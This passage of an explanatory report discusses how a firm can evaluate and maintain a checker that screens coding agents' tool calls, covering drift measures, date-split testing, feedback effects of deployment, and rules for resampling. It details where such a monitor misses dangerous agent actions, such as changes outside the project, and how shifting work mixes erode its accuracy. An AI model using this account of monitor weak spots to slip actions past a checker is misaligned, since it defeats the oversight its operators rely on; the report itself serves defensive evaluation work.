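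The index can raise an alarm when nothing has changed. If the firm compared 100 new calls with a baseline of eight equally common operations, chance alone would push the index above 0.1 nearly one time in five. The firm's real list of operations makes this worse because agent-selected changes outside the project make up only 0.2% of calls. A sample of 100 would contain none of them about 82% of the time, and an empty group makes the index infinite.

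Significance tests have the opposite weakness, since they flag trivial changes in large samples. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 bank customers moved from 50% to 50.5%, and the change was statistically significant on a standard test. The firm has 300,000 calls a month, so almost any test would find a difference. If it tested 20 features a month at the usual 5% level, it would also expect one false alarm a month by chance, and more if it treated calls from the same session as independent.

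The index also measures how much the mix has changed, not how much the change matters. If test runs and folder listings swapped shares, the index would be 0.24, though the false-alarm rate wouldn't change. If agent-selected changes outside the project rose from 0.2% to 0.6% of calls, the index would be only about 0.004. But if 60 of the firm's 150 dangerous calls a month were of this kind, that rise would bring the total to 270.

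Another measure that du Pisanie and colleagues review, the largest relative change in any group, would catch this because it would show a rise of 200%. They warn that it is sensitive to small groups. That sensitivity may be a nuisance for a bank, but the firm's rare groups are often the ones it most wants to watch. With 600 calls expected a month, a tripling is also far too large to be chance, unless one long session produced most of the increase.

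No such measure can distinguish a real change from a change in recording. The two-week spike in code-review sessions that Richards and colleagues found gives an index of about 5, twenty times the threshold for a substantial change, but it was probably a recording change. If so, a firm that reweighted its results to match those two weeks would have prepared for work its agents weren't doing. Before reacting to an alarm, a firm should check whether the logging software changed and whether the number of other sessions changed too. If that number stayed about the same while a new category appeared, a recording change is more likely.

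### Splitting tests by date

A detector can score higher than it should if its training and test data both mix old and new cases. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) showed this with 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malicious. It used the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of malicious apps caught and is 1 for a perfect detector. A well-known detector scored 0.85 when the apps were split at random into training and test sets, but 0.47 when it was trained on apps from 2014 and tested on later ones. A random split usually puts relatives of each malicious app in the training data, whereas in real use new families of malware keep appearing.

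Kan and colleagues give three rules for a fair test:

1. Every training example must be older than every test example.
2. Within each test period, the harmless and harmful examples must come from the same dates.
3. The share of harmful examples must match the share in real use.

Breaking the second rule can make a score too low or too high. When the harmless and malicious apps came from different years, the detector's score was only 0.30. In other cases, a detector might appear to recognise malware when it has only learned to recognise old apps.

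The firm can also split its log by date when developers revise the checker's instructions, so that they don't test the new version on cases they have already studied. They could use calls through June for the revisions, then test the new version separately on each month's calls from July to September. A rising error rate over those months would show how quickly the instructions were going out of date.

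The second rule is harder to follow because dangerous calls are so rare. If the firm combined two years of incidents with last month's ordinary calls, the dangerous calls would mention retired servers and old software versions, and the checker might react to those. The firm would do better to use fewer incidents and take ordinary calls from the same months.

The firm shouldn't expect its results to fall as far as the Android detector's, because malware authors try to avoid detection and nobody updated that detector during the four years of testing. Well-meant mistakes by coding agents may change more slowly, except when a new model arrives.

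### How a checker changes the actions it judges

Deploying the checker causes some changes itself. Agents respond to its refusals with retries and questions, and users adapt too. Anthropic says permission requests had been wearing out engineers at Gusto and pushing them towards switching the checks off, until the company adopted auto mode. Among Anthropic's team and enterprise customers, people who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, though more productive developers may simply have adopted it sooner. If the firm's checked calls also rose by a quarter, and the miss rate and base rate stayed the same, it would expect about 32 missed dangerous calls a month instead of 25.

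*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of such feedback. Its example is a bank that predicts that a borrower may default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. D(θ) is the distribution of cases that results from using a model with settings θ, and the right measure of the model is its average loss on D(θ). When the firm runs a new checker on last month's log, it measures the new checker's performance on the old checker's distribution.

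A change in the mix of work can cancel most of an improvement. Suppose the firm revises the checker so that the false alarm rate for infrastructure work falls from 0.87% to 0.5%. On last month's mix of 70% routine and 30% infrastructure work, the overall rate would fall from 0.4% to 0.29%. But developers who are interrupted less often may give agents more infrastructure work. If its share rises to 60%, the overall rate will be 0.38%, almost as high as before, even though the rate hasn't risen for either kind of work.

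Revising the checker again on the new data may not solve the problem. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable point if the loss has a suitable shape and the distribution doesn't react too strongly to small changes in the model. If these conditions fail, retraining may never reach one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of later work, points out that a suboptimal model stays in use throughout these rounds. Perdomo and colleagues' proof also assumes that the same model produces the same distribution whenever it is used, which a firm can't rely on if its agents receive new models every few months.

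A stable result isn't necessarily a good one either. If a checker blocked nearly all infrastructure work, developers would soon stop giving such work to agents, and the log would contain very little of it. Each new sample would show a low false-alarm rate, and nobody would see a reason to change the checker. The firm could detect this only by noticing that infrastructure work had mostly disappeared from the log, or by asking developers what they no longer used agents for.

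The firm could measure the feedback directly by giving the new checker to a random tenth of its developers for a few weeks and comparing their calls with everyone else's. This would separate the checker's effect on the mix from that of a new model or a busy season. A few weeks may be too short to show slower changes, such as growing trust.

### When to draw a new sample

Telephone engineers had to decide how often to repeat their tests as customers took up new services. Retesting the whole system for every new pattern of use would be very expensive. In *Re-Certification of Software Reliability without Re-Testing*, Wohlin proposes recalculating reliability from the earlier tests and the new operational profile, and testing further only if the result no longer meets the requirement.

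Wohlin's example has four services with an estimated 15 faults, of which testers have found and corrected seven. The system must run for an average of 50 time units between failures. It met this requirement under the old usage profile, but in a simulation of the new one, six of the first seven intervals between failures were between 1 and 30 units. The developers would therefore have to look for more faults before the usage changed. Wohlin warns that the greatest danger is that a service that was rarely used, and so hardly tested, suddenly becomes popular. The method still needed practical trials.

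The firm can apply the same idea more simply, because it has measured error rates for each kind of work and doesn't have to guess at hidden faults. If it can tolerate a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, and the measured rates are 0.87% for infrastructure work and 0.2% for other work, it reaches its limit when infrastructure work makes up about 45% of calls. The PSI would be only about 0.09 at that point, which the usual rule of thumb treats as no substantial change. A limit based on the firm's own requirement is therefore a better trigger than a standard threshold.

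The firm should make the same calculation for misses. If 120 of its 150 dangerous calls came from infrastructure work, doubling that work's share would raise the total to about 257. With a miss rate of 17% for both kinds of work, the firm would expect about 44 misses a month instead of 25.

A workable rule would be:

1. Every month, recalculate the false-alarm rate and the expected number of misses from the current mix.
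2. Keep the test set if both are within limits that the firm fixed in advance and every growing group has enough labelled calls.
3. Otherwise, sample and label more calls from the groups responsible.
4. Draw a new sample straight away when the firm adopts a new model, tool or group of users. When the policy changes, label the affected calls again.

The recalculation can't detect a change within a group, so the firm should compare its forecast with new data. This takes little work for false alarms, because reviewers need to label only about 200 blocked calls a month. If the recalculated rate is 0.6% but the measured rate is 0.9%, the checker is probably making more mistakes within at least one group, and the firm needs new labels there. Misses are harder to check because nobody reviews most of the approved calls, so the firm should repeat its stratified sample on a fixed schedule, perhaps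 every quarter, even if no limit has been crossed.

When the firm replaces the test set, it should run the current checker on both the old and new sets. Because the checker is the same, any difference in results beyond chance will come from the actions or their labels.
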